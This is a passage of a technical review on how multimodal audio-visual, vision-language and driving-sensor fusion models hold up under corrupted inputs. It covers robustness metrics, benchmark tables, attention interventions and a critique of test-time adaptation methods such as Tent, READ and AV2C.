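CAV-MAE's accuracy was 65.50% on clean VGGSound clips and 35.54% on clips with corrupted sound and picture. The drop of 29.96 points gives an absolute robustness of 1 − 0.2996, or 0.70. The relative robustness, which is the share of clean accuracy the model kept, is 1 − 29.96/65.50, or 0.54.

Absolute robustness overrates weak models, because they have little accuracy to lose. In the same test, the accuracy of Wav2CLIP, which compares clips with the names of the classes, fell from 24.32% to 4.99%. Its absolute robustness is 0.81, higher than CAV-MAE's, but its relative robustness is only 0.21. Relative robustness, however, doesn't account for correct guesses. On a task with two equally common classes, a model that drops from 90% accuracy to chance, which is 50%, still scores 0.56.

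### Comparison with the best single modality

Both scores compare a model with itself on clean data, so neither can show whether combining the modalities still helps. That takes a comparison with each modality alone, on the same shifted data:

**fusion gain = fused accuracy − accuracy of the best single modality**

The table applies both kinds of measure to two results from the section on training. One is for Ni and colleagues' attention layer on Kinetics-Sounds with the soundtrack replaced by noise. The other is for ConFu, Koutoupis and colleagues' contrastive method, on bird videos with heavy image noise.

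| | Clean | Noisy | Relative robustness | Best single modality | Fusion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 67.0% | 34.7% | 0.52 | 57.0% (video) | −22.3 |
| ConFu | 71.4% | 30.2% | 0.42 | 31.1% (sound) | −0.9 |

The attention layer ranks higher on relative robustness, but it scored 22 points below what the undamaged video could achieve alone. ConFu kept less of its clean accuracy mainly because few of the birds can be identified by sound alone, while fusion itself hardly reduced its accuracy.

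The result also depends on how performance on video "alone" is measured. The 57.0% comes from a network trained only on video. The combined network scores 40.3% when it can attend only to video, and measured against that score, the attention layer's shortfall is 5.6 points. The first comparison helps a developer decide whether to use fusion at all, and the second tests whether the combined network makes good use of the video features it has learned.

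Fusion can hurt performance even without added corruption. *When Fusion Fails* (2026) describes a brain-imaging task that uses three types of MRI scan. The T1 scans were high-resolution, while the other two types had only 10% of the slices. Using all three gave a Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true regions) of 0.695, against 0.703 for T1 alone. The difference is small, but the extra scans should have helped. In *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026), partly corrupted radio-tag signals could hurt a model more than missing ones. A thorough test should therefore also measure performance with the damaged modality switched off.

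An average gain can also hide gains and losses on individual examples. For about 5% of the bird video clips, only the audio-visual combination was correct. A fusion gain near zero may mean that fusion changes little, or that it corrects the predictions for some clips and makes as many others wrong.

### When sight and sound fail together

AVRobustBench, the benchmark by Maharana and colleagues, corrupts the test clips of four datasets:

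- AudioSet: 16,742 clips of 527 kinds of sound
- VGGSound: 14,046 clips in 309 classes
- Kinetics-Sounds: 3,111 clips in 32 classes
- Epic-Kitchens: 205 videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, averaging 7.4 minutes

There are 15 corruptions, each with five levels of severity, for a total of 75 settings. All of them affect both modalities. For rain, drops cover the frames while a recording of heavy rain plays over the soundtrack. Smoke combines a grey haze with sirens and alarms. "Interference" rotates the frames and silences up to half of the audio. For most corruptions, the added sound at level five is as powerful as the original. The visual and audio changes match in type and severity but are not synchronized, so a gust in the soundtrack need not coincide with a blurred frame.

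The table shows results for unadapted models at level five, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | VGGSound: clean → corrupted | Absolute | Relative | Kinetics-Sounds: clean → corrupted | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 65.5% → 35.5% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 88.1% → 58.2% | 0.66 |
| EquiAV | 61.9% → 33.8% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 86.0% → 63.7% | 0.74 |
| UAVM | 65.8% → 27.4% | 0.62 | 0.42 | 78.1% → 48.1% | 0.62 |
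| AudioCLIP | 26.8% → 11.1% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 51.0% → 23.6% | 0.46 |
| ImageBind | 28.2% → 10.3% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 52.5% → 26.8% | 0.51 |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3% → 5.0% | 0.81 | 0.21 | 52.7% → 17.3% | 0.33 |

The first three models are supervised and learned from labelled clips from each dataset. The other three learned by contrastive training. They classify a clip by comparing its sound and its picture separately with the class names, then averaging the two results. On VGGSound, the contrastive models have the three best absolute scores, but none has a better relative score than the weakest supervised model.

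Maharana and colleagues argue that contrastive training makes the representations sensitive to noise. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the two groups also differ in their encoders, use of labels and fusion method. CAV-MAE and EquiAV also had contrastive pretraining.

Comparing CAV-MAE with UAVM is more informative. They are almost equally accurate on clean VGGSound, but CAV-MAE scores 8 points higher on corrupted clips. CAV-MAE has a joint attention layer, whereas UAVM processes sound and picture separately and averages its predictions. This is some evidence that joint attention helps even when both modalities are damaged, though the two models also have different encoders.

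The averages hide large differences between corruptions. CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound ranges from 17.3% under heavy compression to 54.9% under interference. VideoLLaMA-2, an audio-visual language model, kept 72% of its clean accuracy under compression, compared with 26% for CAV-MAE, but under shot noise it kept 27%, compared with 32% for CAV-MAE. Robustness also varies by task. On Epic-Kitchens, the model TIM had a relative robustness of 0.86 when naming actions and 0.73 when naming objects.

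Maharana and colleagues also applied each half of their corruptions separately to CAV-MAE's inputs.

| Corrupted | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 88.1% |
| Video only | 56.0% | 75.5% |
| Audio only | 50.5% | 81.0% |
| Both | 35.5% | 58.2% |
| Both, if the effects were independent | 43.2% | 69.4% |

The last row is a calculation. On VGGSound, the model keeps 86% of its clean accuracy when the video is corrupted and 77% when the audio is. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 0.86 × 0.77, or 66%, when both are corrupted, but it keeps only 54%. This would be expected if a clean modality compensates for a corrupted one, and it agrees with the joint losses in *SnapBench*.

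None of these figures separates information that the corruption destroyed from information that the model failed to use. In a small test, 30 volunteers watched 30 difficult clips at level five and identified about 89% of them. They chose from 20 labels while the models choose from 309, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the raw figures suggest. Even so, the volunteers' accuracy shows that much of the information in those clips survived the corruption.

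### Similarity and distance inside the model

Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors of two modalities point in the same direction:

**cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)**

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity of matching pairs means little without the similarity of mismatched ones. If a clip's picture and sound have a similarity of 0.80, but the same picture has a similarity of 0.79 with an unrelated sound, the vectors barely distinguish the matching sound from the unrelated one. A model with similarities of 0.30 and 0.05 is much better aligned because it separates the two more clearly.

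Maharana and colleagues tested the alignment between pictures and sound by using CAV-MAE's picture vectors to search for the matching soundtracks among 1,545 VGGSound clips. The right soundtrack came first for 12.6% of clean clips and 1.5% of corrupted ones. The retrieval score therefore fell to about an eighth of its clean value, while the classification score stayed above half of its clean value. The tasks differ, since retrieval has to find one particular clip and classification only its class, but the result shows that a classifier can still work fairly well after most of the measured alignment has gone.

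Closer alignment can also hurt performance, because it can erase information that only one modality has. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) varied the strength of an alignment loss and the kind of information in the data. Alignment helped when both modalities held the same useful information, but it could hurt when each held something different. When the data contained both kinds of information, an intermediate strength worked best. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) found that the link between alignment and performance depends on the dataset. It was strong for paired images and sounds of digits, and weak or negative for sentiment tasks in which language holds information that the other modalities lack.

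When one modality fails, a model can fall back on the information that both modalities share, so alignment could improve robustness under a shift even if it reduces accuracy on clean data. Neither of these findings is a direct test of that trade-off.

Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input's representation is. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Mahalanobis distance tracked accuracy across datasets, so such a measure can flag batches of inputs on which accuracy is likely to be low. It is less useful for explaining why accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of two features. Moving an input five standard deviations along the second feature greatly increases its distance but doesn't change the prediction, while moving it one standard deviation along the first may change the prediction. A distance calculated from the fused vector also doesn't show which modality caused the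 change.

Pixel-level measures of image difference can also mislead. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, compares detectors trained on foggy images with systems that remove the fog first. Training on foggy images worked better, and two standard measures of image quality (PSNR and SSIM) did not predict detector performance.

### Restoring clean text representations

Attention weights, and ratios such as Modality Importance that summarise them by modality, can misrepresent what a model uses. *SnapBench* showed that a model can depend heavily on an image that gets little of its attention. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

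*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find out how visual information reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last token can attend to the image tokens directly, or the question tokens can collect the information first and pass it on.

Their noise-image experiment worked as follows:

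1. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on an image and a question and saved the vectors of the question tokens at every layer.
2. They ran it again with random pixels in place of the image.
3. During this second run, they overwrote the question tokens' vectors with the saved ones.

If the model now answers correctly, the information must have come through the text. On simple drawings of coloured shapes, it always did. The table shows the results for photographs and two further experiments. In one, the image and the question tokens' vectors came from different pictures and supported different answers. In the other, the researchers blocked attention by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity before softmax.

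| Task | No usable image | Noise image, clean text vectors | Answer follows text in a conflict | Last token cannot attend to image | Question tokens cannot attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 9.6% | 81.9% | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects | 26.4% | 94.9% | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the image | 22.7% | 95.8% | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

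In object naming, the question tokens held enough visual information for 82% accuracy, but the model normally didn't use it. When image and text disagreed, the model followed the image 97% of the time. When the last token could no longer attend to the image, accuracy stayed the same, apparently because the model switched to the text. An attention map would show how much weight the last token gave the image, but not that the model normally relied on that connection or that it could answer as accurately without it.

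Salazar and colleagues therefore warn that blocking a connection shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model normally does. The fallback is also not universal. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking attention from question tokens to the image lowered accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. This result is hard to reconcile with LLaVA-1.5 having a direct route for naming objects.

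The 81.9% to 100% range is somewhat inflated because it covers only questions the model had answered correctly with the clean image, and the test considered only a fixed list of answers. For the position of drawn shapes, the model ranked "center" first in 399 of 400 cases. "Center" was excluded from scoring because it was not on the list, and the correct direction always ranked first among the listed words.

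A shift in the images can change the route even when the question stays the same. When asked about an object's position, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the image tokens on drawings and the text tokens on photographs. The noise itself also seems to have lowered accuracy. When a black image replaced the random pixels, accuracy at naming objects in photographs rose from 81.9% to 91.7%. The test had only 144 photographs, but the difference fits the finding that a corrupted signal can be worse than none.

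### Blocking distraction through text tokens

*BACK TO THE QUESTION* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the relevant image intact and adds up to five irrelevant ones to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions about single images. With five distractors, three vision-language models lost an average of 13.3 points. Black images of the same size lowered scores by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the distractors showed and not from the longer input. Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost.

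Total attention to images changed little when distractors were added. At the position where Qwen2.5-VL produces its answer, images received 3.6% of the attention without distractors and 5.1% with five. Question tokens put 10% to 15% of their attention on images in either case. But the relevant image's share of the attention to images fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five. A ratio of text attention to image attention would not show this drop.

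Huynh and colleagues blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 (numbered from 0) to find out which connections caused the errors. They tested 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with five, and 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in every rotation of the options.

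| Blocked connection | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From distractors to the answer position only | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Preventing text tokens from attending to the distractors corrected about 1,090 answers and made about 200 correct ones wrong. Preventing only the answer position from attending to them had almost no effect, because most of the repairable damage had already reached the question tokens. People would naturally inspect the answer position's row of the attention map first, but that row doesn't show this earlier damage.

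The comparison with the last row is less fair because that mask also prevents the relevant image from attending to the system prompt, and it was designed for models trained with it. When Huynh and colleagues trained with such a mask, it worked much better.

The objection about fallback routes applies less to these results. A model that keeps its accuracy after attention is blocked may have switched to another route, but if blocking restores correct answers, it must have removed something harmful. Attention to distractors does not explain every failure, because blocking it entirely in all 28 layers repaired 76% of failures.

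Huynh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions with distractors, which raised accuracy with five distractors from 51.4% to 64.1%. Adding a loss that kept answers consistent with and without distractors raised accuracy to 67.0%. Both versions moved attention from the distractors to the relevant image, so this change in attention alone does not explain the additional 2.9 points.

A similar intervention could answer the open question about fog in CAV-MAE. One run would combine attention weights saved from the clear clip with values from the foggy clip, and another would do the reverse. Comparing the two runs' accuracy would show how much of the drop comes from misplaced attention and how much from damaged values.

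### Simulated and recorded conditions

Xue and colleagues warn that researchers usually test fusion on a few public datasets that represent real use poorly. Much of the evidence on attention under shift is also limited because it comes from tests with software-generated fog, noise and rain.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tests how well such software predicts performance in real conditions. It takes models that label every pixel of a street scene and compares their scores on synthetic corruptions with those on photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The synthetic set contains the same 15 types as the video corruptions in Kinetics50-C.

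| Synthetic corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones overall. Fog is an exception, since synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness result is less surprising, because brightening an image is a poor imitation of night. The correlations show whether a test ranks models correctly, not whether it accurately predicts how much performance they lose. These models also use only a camera.

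For fusion, the balance between modalities also matters. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a camera, lidar (a laser scanner) and two radars around Beijing in winter. They trained detectors on recordings from clear conditions, then tested them on recordings from bad conditions and on clear recordings with simulated damage. The table gives scores for locating cars in 3D. The simulated figures are the ones listed under the 3D_Corruptions_AD toolkit.

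| Condition | Lidar alone | Camera alone | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow, recorded | 54.1 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| Light snow, simulated | 25.6 | 21.8 | 28.1 |
| Moderate snow, recorded | 58.2 | 9.1 | 59.6 |
| Moderate snow, simulated | 22.7 | 15.4 | 26.0 |
| Fog, recorded | 37.6 | 7.9 | 37.6 |
| Fog, simulated | 24.4 | 29.9 | 25.6 |
| Glare, recorded | 31.1 | 22.4 | 32.0 |
| Glare, simulated | 24.6 | 15.5 | 31.3 |

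Simulated snow looks far too harsh for lidar, but the simulated and recorded snow come from different scenes. Across the simulated conditions, lidar repeatedly scores 33.2 and the camera 38.8, which suggests that some conditions leave one sensor's data unchanged. If those are the clean scores, lidar did better in real snow than in the clear scenes, so the snowy scenes must have been easier in other ways.

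Unusually difficult scenes probably don't explain the fog result, because lidar coped well with the recorded fog. The camera scored only 7.9 in those scenes, compared with 29.9 in simulated fog. Lidar led the camera by 30 points in real fog but trailed it by more than five in simulated fog, so a fusion method tuned on the simulation could learn to favour the wrong sensor. Lidar normally beats a single camera at this task, so the camera's lead in the simulated scenes is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

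In recorded light snow, the fused detector scored ten points below lidar alone, so the fusion gain was negative outside the laboratory. Part of that gap may come from the two detectors' different architectures. The fused detector also combines its inputs with convolutions, not attention. In fog, the scores for lidar alone and for both sensors are identical, which could be a copying error.

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the recorded one. Simulated glare meets this standard for the fused detector, which scored 31.3 in simulation and 32.0 on recorded data. But the simulated score was 31% too low for the camera alone and 21% too low for lidar alone, so the fused score can be realistic even when the simulated inputs are not.

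Simulators may also predetermine which sensors fail. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), weather in the driving simulator CARLA affects mainly the camera and leaves lidar and radar in ideal condition. A fusion model trained there could learn to rely on lidar in any fog. The paper applies physical models of rain and fog to the lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, citing recordings in which bad weather hardly affected radar. In *FogDrive*, where radar is also insensitive to fog, adding radar improved camera and lidar fusion at all three fog densities. Such datasets can test whether a model learns to use the reliable sensor, but real-world recordings are needed to establish which sensor is reliable.

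## Retraining the attention layer on unlabelled test data

When fog covers a camera, a deployed model has no labels from which to learn that the camera is now the weaker sensor. Yang and colleagues argue that correcting this reliability bias, the gap in useful information between the modalities, requires changing the fusion layer. Video is normally a better guide to an action than sound, but in a fog test on part of the Kinetics data, video alone became less accurate than sound alone. A fusion layer that still favours video, as it did in training, then relies most on the worse input. Making foggy frames statistically similar to clear ones would reduce the distribution shift, but it would not restore the details the fog hid, so the bias would remain.

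### Why Tent does not remove the bias

A normalisation layer standardises its input and then rescales each channel as x′ = s·x + b. In CAV-MAE, the channels are the 768 numbers in each token. Tent learns new values of s and b by minimising entropy. In networks with batch normalisation, it also replaces the means and standard deviations stored during training with those of the test batch. *Tent* reports that, on heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, replacing these statistics alone cut the error rate from 67.2% to 42.6%, and the full method cut it to 37.3%. The new statistics therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement.

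CAV-MAE cannot benefit in that way because it uses layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread afresh from each token and so has no stored statistics to replace. Tent can change only the scales and shifts, and a layer applies the same scale and shift to a channel in every token (*MixTTA*, 2026). This gives Tent only imprecise control over how much the model relies on each modality.

The table shows mean accuracy at the highest severity in Yang and colleagues' tests. EATA is a variant of Tent that updates the same parameters but leaves out clips the model is unsure about. READ is Yang and colleagues' own method.

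| Benchmark and corrupted modality | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C, video | 59.9% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Kinetics50-C, audio | 69.3% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 71.1% |
| VGGSound-C, video | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| VGGSound-C, audio | 25.6% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

Tent makes little difference in the first three rows, but accuracy collapses in the fourth. (The 25.6% is probably slightly too high, because the entry for traffic noise repeats the one for wind.) With the soundtrack corrupted, about three-quarters of the model's initial predictions on VGGSound-C were wrong, and Tent made the model more confident in them. A long run of updates also contributes, but it is harmful mainly when the model starts from poor predictions. In batches of 64, Tent makes 220 updates per corruption on VGGSound-C and only 39 on Kinetics50-C, yet the same 220 updates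 did no such damage on VGGSound-C when the video was corrupted instead.

Entropy is also zero when a model confidently gives every clip the same answer. The *Tent* paper acknowledges that minimising entropy on a single prediction has this trivial solution, and relies on parameters shared across a batch to prevent it, which makes the solution harder to reach but still possible. In *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting*, Maharana, Mehra and colleagues (2026) ran Tent through all 15 video corruptions of Kinetics50-C without resetting the model. Accuracy settled at about 2%, which is what a model would score by giving every clip the same answer on 50 equally common classes.

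EATA raised accuracy by almost four points by updating the normalisation layers on the more confident clips, so these layers did not cause the collapse. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes noisy test samples and repeated updates as weaknesses of Tent. The original Tent paper had already reported a similar failure on images alone. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this error rate to 79.8%.

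### How READ works

READ updates only the matrices and biases that produce the queries, keys and values in CAV-MAE's joint layer, leaving the encoders, normalisation layers and classifier unchanged. These three 768 × 768 matrices and their biases contain about 1.8 million parameters, compared with the 0.2 million that Tent updates. READ is still faster, taking 134 seconds on the VGGSound test clips compared with Tent's 210, because it backpropagates through only one layer.

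Its main loss depends on p, the highest class probability for a clip:

**L = p log(eγ/p)**

Here e is 2.718 and γ is a confidence threshold, which Yang and colleagues set to 1/e, or about 0.37, in all their main experiments. That makes eγ equal to 1, so the loss becomes p log(1/p), or

**L = −p log p**

This is the entropy formula with only the top class's term kept. The slope of the loss with respect to p is log γ − log p, which is −1 − log p at this threshold. Each update moves p in the direction that lowers the loss. At p = 0.9 the slope is −0.89, so the update raises p. At p = 0.2 it is +0.61, so the update lowers p. Minimising ordinary entropy would raise p in both cases. For example, with 50 classes and the remaining 0.8 split equally among the other 49, the slope of the entropy at p = 0.2 is −2.5.

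Yang and colleagues describe the loss as eliminating the influence of low-confidence predictions, but their proof contradicts this. Below the threshold of 0.37, the loss's slope gets steeper as the top class's probability p falls, reaching +2.0 at p = 0.05. READ therefore pushes the probability of a weak prediction lower instead of ignoring it. This helps when the top class is wrong and hurts when it is right, and with 309 classes, a correct answer may well have a probability below 0.37. They found that accuracy was stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but tested this only on the 50-class dataset.

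They also conclude that the most confident predictions contribute most. This is true of the slope with respect to p, but a network can change p only through the scores that enter the softmax, and p responds less to those scores as it nears 0 or 1. Multiplying that slope by p(1 − p) gives the slope with respect to the top class's score.

| Top probability p | Slope with respect to p | Slope with respect to the top score |
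|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | −0.89 | −0.08 |
| 0.70 | −0.64 | −0.14 |
| 0.20 | +0.61 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | +2.00 | +0.09 |

By this measure, predictions at about 0.7 get the strongest reinforcement, and a clip at 0.99 has almost no effect. A weak prediction lowers its own score slightly more than a prediction at 0.9 raises its own.

READ adds a second term to prevent the model from predicting the same class for every clip. It sums the probabilities for each class over the batch, applies a softmax to the totals, and penalises low entropy in the result. The softmax makes this term very sensitive to differences between the totals. Suppose one of 50 classes has a total of 5 in a batch of 64 clips and the others share the rest equally. That class holds 8% of the probability, but its share after the softmax is 48%. The term therefore relies on test classes arriving in a fairly even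 mix, which would not happen if a camera filmed the same activity for an hour.

### The loss or the layer

READ differs from Tent in both its loss and the parameters it updates. Yang and colleagues tested the combinations on Kinetics50-C.

| Loss | Parameters updated | Fog | Traffic noise | Mean of 15 video corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.7% | 65.5% | 59.9% |
| Entropy (Tent) | Normalisation | 34.9% | 67.4% | 59.4% |
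| Entropy | Queries, keys and values | 22.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% |
| READ's | Normalisation | 50.9% | 67.4% | 61.3% |
| READ's | Queries, keys and values | 57.4% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| READ's | Both | 58.1% | 69.3% | 62.9% |

In fog, retraining the attention layer with ordinary entropy was the worst option, scoring 12 points below Tent. With READ's loss, retraining it scored 6.5 points higher than retraining the normalisation layers. Retraining this layer seems to amplify the loss's effect, good or bad. In traffic noise, where most predictions start out correct, the choice of loss made no difference, and retraining the attention layer scored 1.6 points higher than retraining the normalisation layers with either loss. All versions of READ's loss tested here include the balancing term, so the results do not show how much the −p log p term achieves by itself.

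Fog is also an unusually favourable case for READ, which gained 10.7 points on it, compared with an average of 2.0 on the other 14 video corruptions. On VGGSound-C, however, fog was the only video corruption on which READ scored below the unadapted model (55.0% against 55.6%).

The late-fusion results are harder to reconcile with the idea that READ works by rebalancing attention, because the late-fusion model has no attention between audio and video. Applying READ's loss to that model's normalisation layers still raised its accuracy on VGGSound-C with corrupted audio from 23.5% to 30.0%. This 6.5-point gain is nearly as large as the 6.8-point gain from the full method on the joint model. At least on this benchmark, the loss can evidently improve the features enough to account for a gain of that size.

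### How far READ moves the attention

Yang and colleagues also recorded the mean attention weight per token pair in each block, averaged over the adaptation run. The table gives the weight from audio queries to video keys, in units of 1/10,000. The share of the audio queries' attention that goes to video is in brackets.

| | Clean | Fog on the video | Traffic noise on the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
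| No adaptation | 30.9 (61%) | 26.4 (52%) | 30.2 (59%) |
| Tent | 30.8 (60%) | 26.4 (52%) | 32.4 (64%) |
| READ | 30.2 (59%) | 23.6 (46%) | 35.9 (70%) |

With READ, the weight on video was 30.2 on clean clips and 23.6 in fog. Yang and colleagues present this drop as evidence that READ makes the model focus on the more reliable modality. But most of the drop also occurs without adaptation, when the weight falls from 30.9 to 26.4. In fog, READ itself lowered video's share from 52% to 46%.

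The traffic result is stronger evidence. Without adaptation, the noise shifted attention slightly towards the damaged soundtrack. READ reversed this and raised the share of audio queries' attention that went to video well above its level on clean data. Because these figures average over the whole run, including early batches when the layer had hardly changed, the final shift was probably larger.

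In fog, Tent's attention weights were almost identical to the unadapted model's, yet its accuracy was 12 points lower. Unless the block averages hide large changes in individual heads, this drop was not caused by attention moving to the wrong modality. Tent's updates must have damaged the features or pushed predictions towards a few classes.

Under READ's loss, attention shifts only because the shift makes already fairly confident predictions more confident. Nothing in the loss identifies the damaged modality, so a confident model may be relying on the wrong one.

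### When both modalities are damaged

When the soundtrack is clean, READ can shift attention to it. AVRobustBench removes that option by corrupting sound and picture together. Maharana and colleagues adapted CAV-MAE separately to each of the 15 paired corruptions at the highest severity, in batches of 16.

| Method | Parameters updated | VGGSound-2C | Kinetics-2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.5% | 58.2% |
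| Tent | Normalisation | 19.1% | 58.3% |
| SuMi | Normalisation | 35.6% | 60.9% |
| EATA | Normalisation | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| READ | Queries, keys and values | 38.7% | 62.3% |
| AV2C | Queries, keys and values | 44.1% | 62.3% |

The model scores 65.5% and 88.1% on the clean versions. SuMi, the method from *Smoothing the Shift*, selects clips on which the model is moderately confident and encourages agreement between the modalities' predictions. It gained 2.8 points on Kinetics-2C and almost nothing on VGGSound-2C, where it also ran at a tenth of the learning rate.

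READ improved average accuracy on both datasets but failed severely under some corruptions. On VGGSound-2C, it reduced accuracy under the "underwater" corruption from 42.2% to 25.7%, and it also did worse than no adaptation under speckle noise, compression and interference.

Maharana and colleagues attribute READ's weakness to a modality bias that grows during adaptation. Under Gaussian noise on VGGSound-2C, the mean weight from audio queries to video keys rose from 13.09 to 20.04 (again in units of 1/10,000) over 100 batches, which increased video's share of the audio queries' attention from 26% to 39%. They regard this shift as a mistake that compounds with each batch, because sound is the more informative modality on this dataset.

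This explanation is hard to reconcile with READ's results under Gaussian noise, its greatest success on the benchmark, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 38.3%. AV2C, their alternative, also scored 38.3% under this noise, but it moved attention towards audio, while READ moved it towards video. This suggests that the direction mattered little here, although they recorded attention with batches of 64 and accuracy with batches of 16, so the runs do not match exactly. Noise can also change which modality is more useful, so more attention to video is not necessarily an error. Measuring attention under the underwater corruption, where READ did fail, would test the explanation better.

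The results also do not clearly show that READ works less well when both modalities are damaged. Maharana and colleagues ran READ on each half of their corruptions separately as well.

| Corrupted modality | READ's gain, VGGSound-2C | READ's gain, Kinetics-2C |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | −0.9 | +1.6 |
| Audio only | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| Both | +3.2 | +4.2 |

READ gained the most percentage points when both audio and video were corrupted, but there was also more accuracy to recover in that case. On VGGSound-2C, it recovered 11% of the lost accuracy with both corrupted and 19% with only audio corrupted. On Kinetics-2C, it recovered 14% with both corrupted, 12% with only video corrupted and 18% with only audio corrupted. READ therefore fails to recover most of the lost accuracy in every condition, and a clean second modality helps it less consistently than the theory of reliability bias would predict.

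### AV2C

AV2C updates the same parameters as READ but takes its loss from EATA. It minimises ordinary entropy, with a weight on each clip that depends on the clip's entropy H:

**w = exp(H₀ − H) if H < H₀, and 0 otherwise**

The cut-off H₀ is 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes, which gives 2.29 for VGGSound's 309 classes. A clip with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 6.0, one with an entropy of 2.0 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets none. AV2C therefore ignores the weak predictions that READ pushes down.

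A second filter removes clips that resemble recent ones. AV2C keeps a running average of its predicted probabilities and uses a clip only if the cosine similarity between its prediction and that average is below 0.05. This threshold is strict. If the average were perfectly even across C classes, its similarity to a fully confident prediction would be 1/√C, which is 0.057 for 309 classes and 0.177 for 32, so the filter would remove the clip in both cases. The filter should therefore favour clips from classes that have been rare in recent batches, and it should exclude more clips when there are fewer classes.

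On VGGSound-2C, AV2C was 5.3 points more accurate than READ. On Kinetics-2C the two were tied, even though Maharana and colleagues had tripled AV2C's learning rate there. With only the video corrupted on VGGSound-2C, AV2C scored 55.2%, slightly below the unadapted model's 56.0%. With only the audio corrupted on Kinetics-2C, it gained 0.2 points, while READ gained 1.3. Under compression on VGGSound-2C, it scored 21.2%, below EATA's 25.6%.

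EATA is the most useful comparison, because it has much the same loss as AV2C but does not update the attention layer's projections. It beat READ on VGGSound-2C by over four points. AV2C, which differs from EATA mainly in moving the updates to the queries, keys and values, scored only 1.1 points higher than EATA on VGGSound-2C and 1.2 higher on Kinetics-2C. Yang and colleagues found similar gains in an ablation with READ's loss, where updating the attention layer instead of the normalisation layers added an average of 1.2 points across the video corruptions of Kinetics50-C and 0.8 across the audio ones. Retraining the attention layer seems to add about one point, apart from special cases such as fog, and the choice of which predictions to learn from often adds much more. Zhao and colleagues' later method, which also focuses on attention, did slightly better than READ in a comparison by Li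 and colleagues, scoring 57.5% against 56.9% on VGGSound-C with corrupted video.

### Adapting without a reset

All of these results come from models that returned to their original parameters before each new corruption. A deployed model would not know when the corruption had changed. Yang and colleagues tried READ on a changing sequence of corruptions and reported that it remained robust, but later tests contradict this. In the 2026 study by Maharana and colleagues, READ scored 50.0% on the first video corruption in Kinetics50-C, Gaussian noise, about three points better than no adaptation. By the fifteenth, JPEG compression, it had fallen to 27.3%, while the unadapted model scored 62.0%.

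| Test without resets | No adaptation | READ |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50-C, video corrupted | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| Kinetics50-C, audio corrupted | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| VGGSound-C, video corrupted | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| VGGSound-C, audio corrupted | 25.0% | 18.1% |

READ did worst when the corruption affected the more informative modality, the problem it was designed to solve. Batch size may partly explain the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. The later study used batches of 32 instead of 64 at the same learning rate, so READ made twice as many updates. In the AVRobustBench tests, which used batches of 16 and no resets, READ averaged 33.9% on Kinetics-2C, compared with 58.2% for the unadapted model. AV2C averaged 59.8%, slightly above the unadapted model, which again suggests that ignoring weak predictions works better than reversing them.

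READ changes only the fusion layer's projections, so all of this damage must be there. But adapting those projections to one corruption can also help the model handle others. The 2026 study adapted them to a single corruption, froze them, and tested the model on the rest. After adaptation to Gaussian noise, the model beat the original on shot and impulse noise and on many unrelated corruptions.

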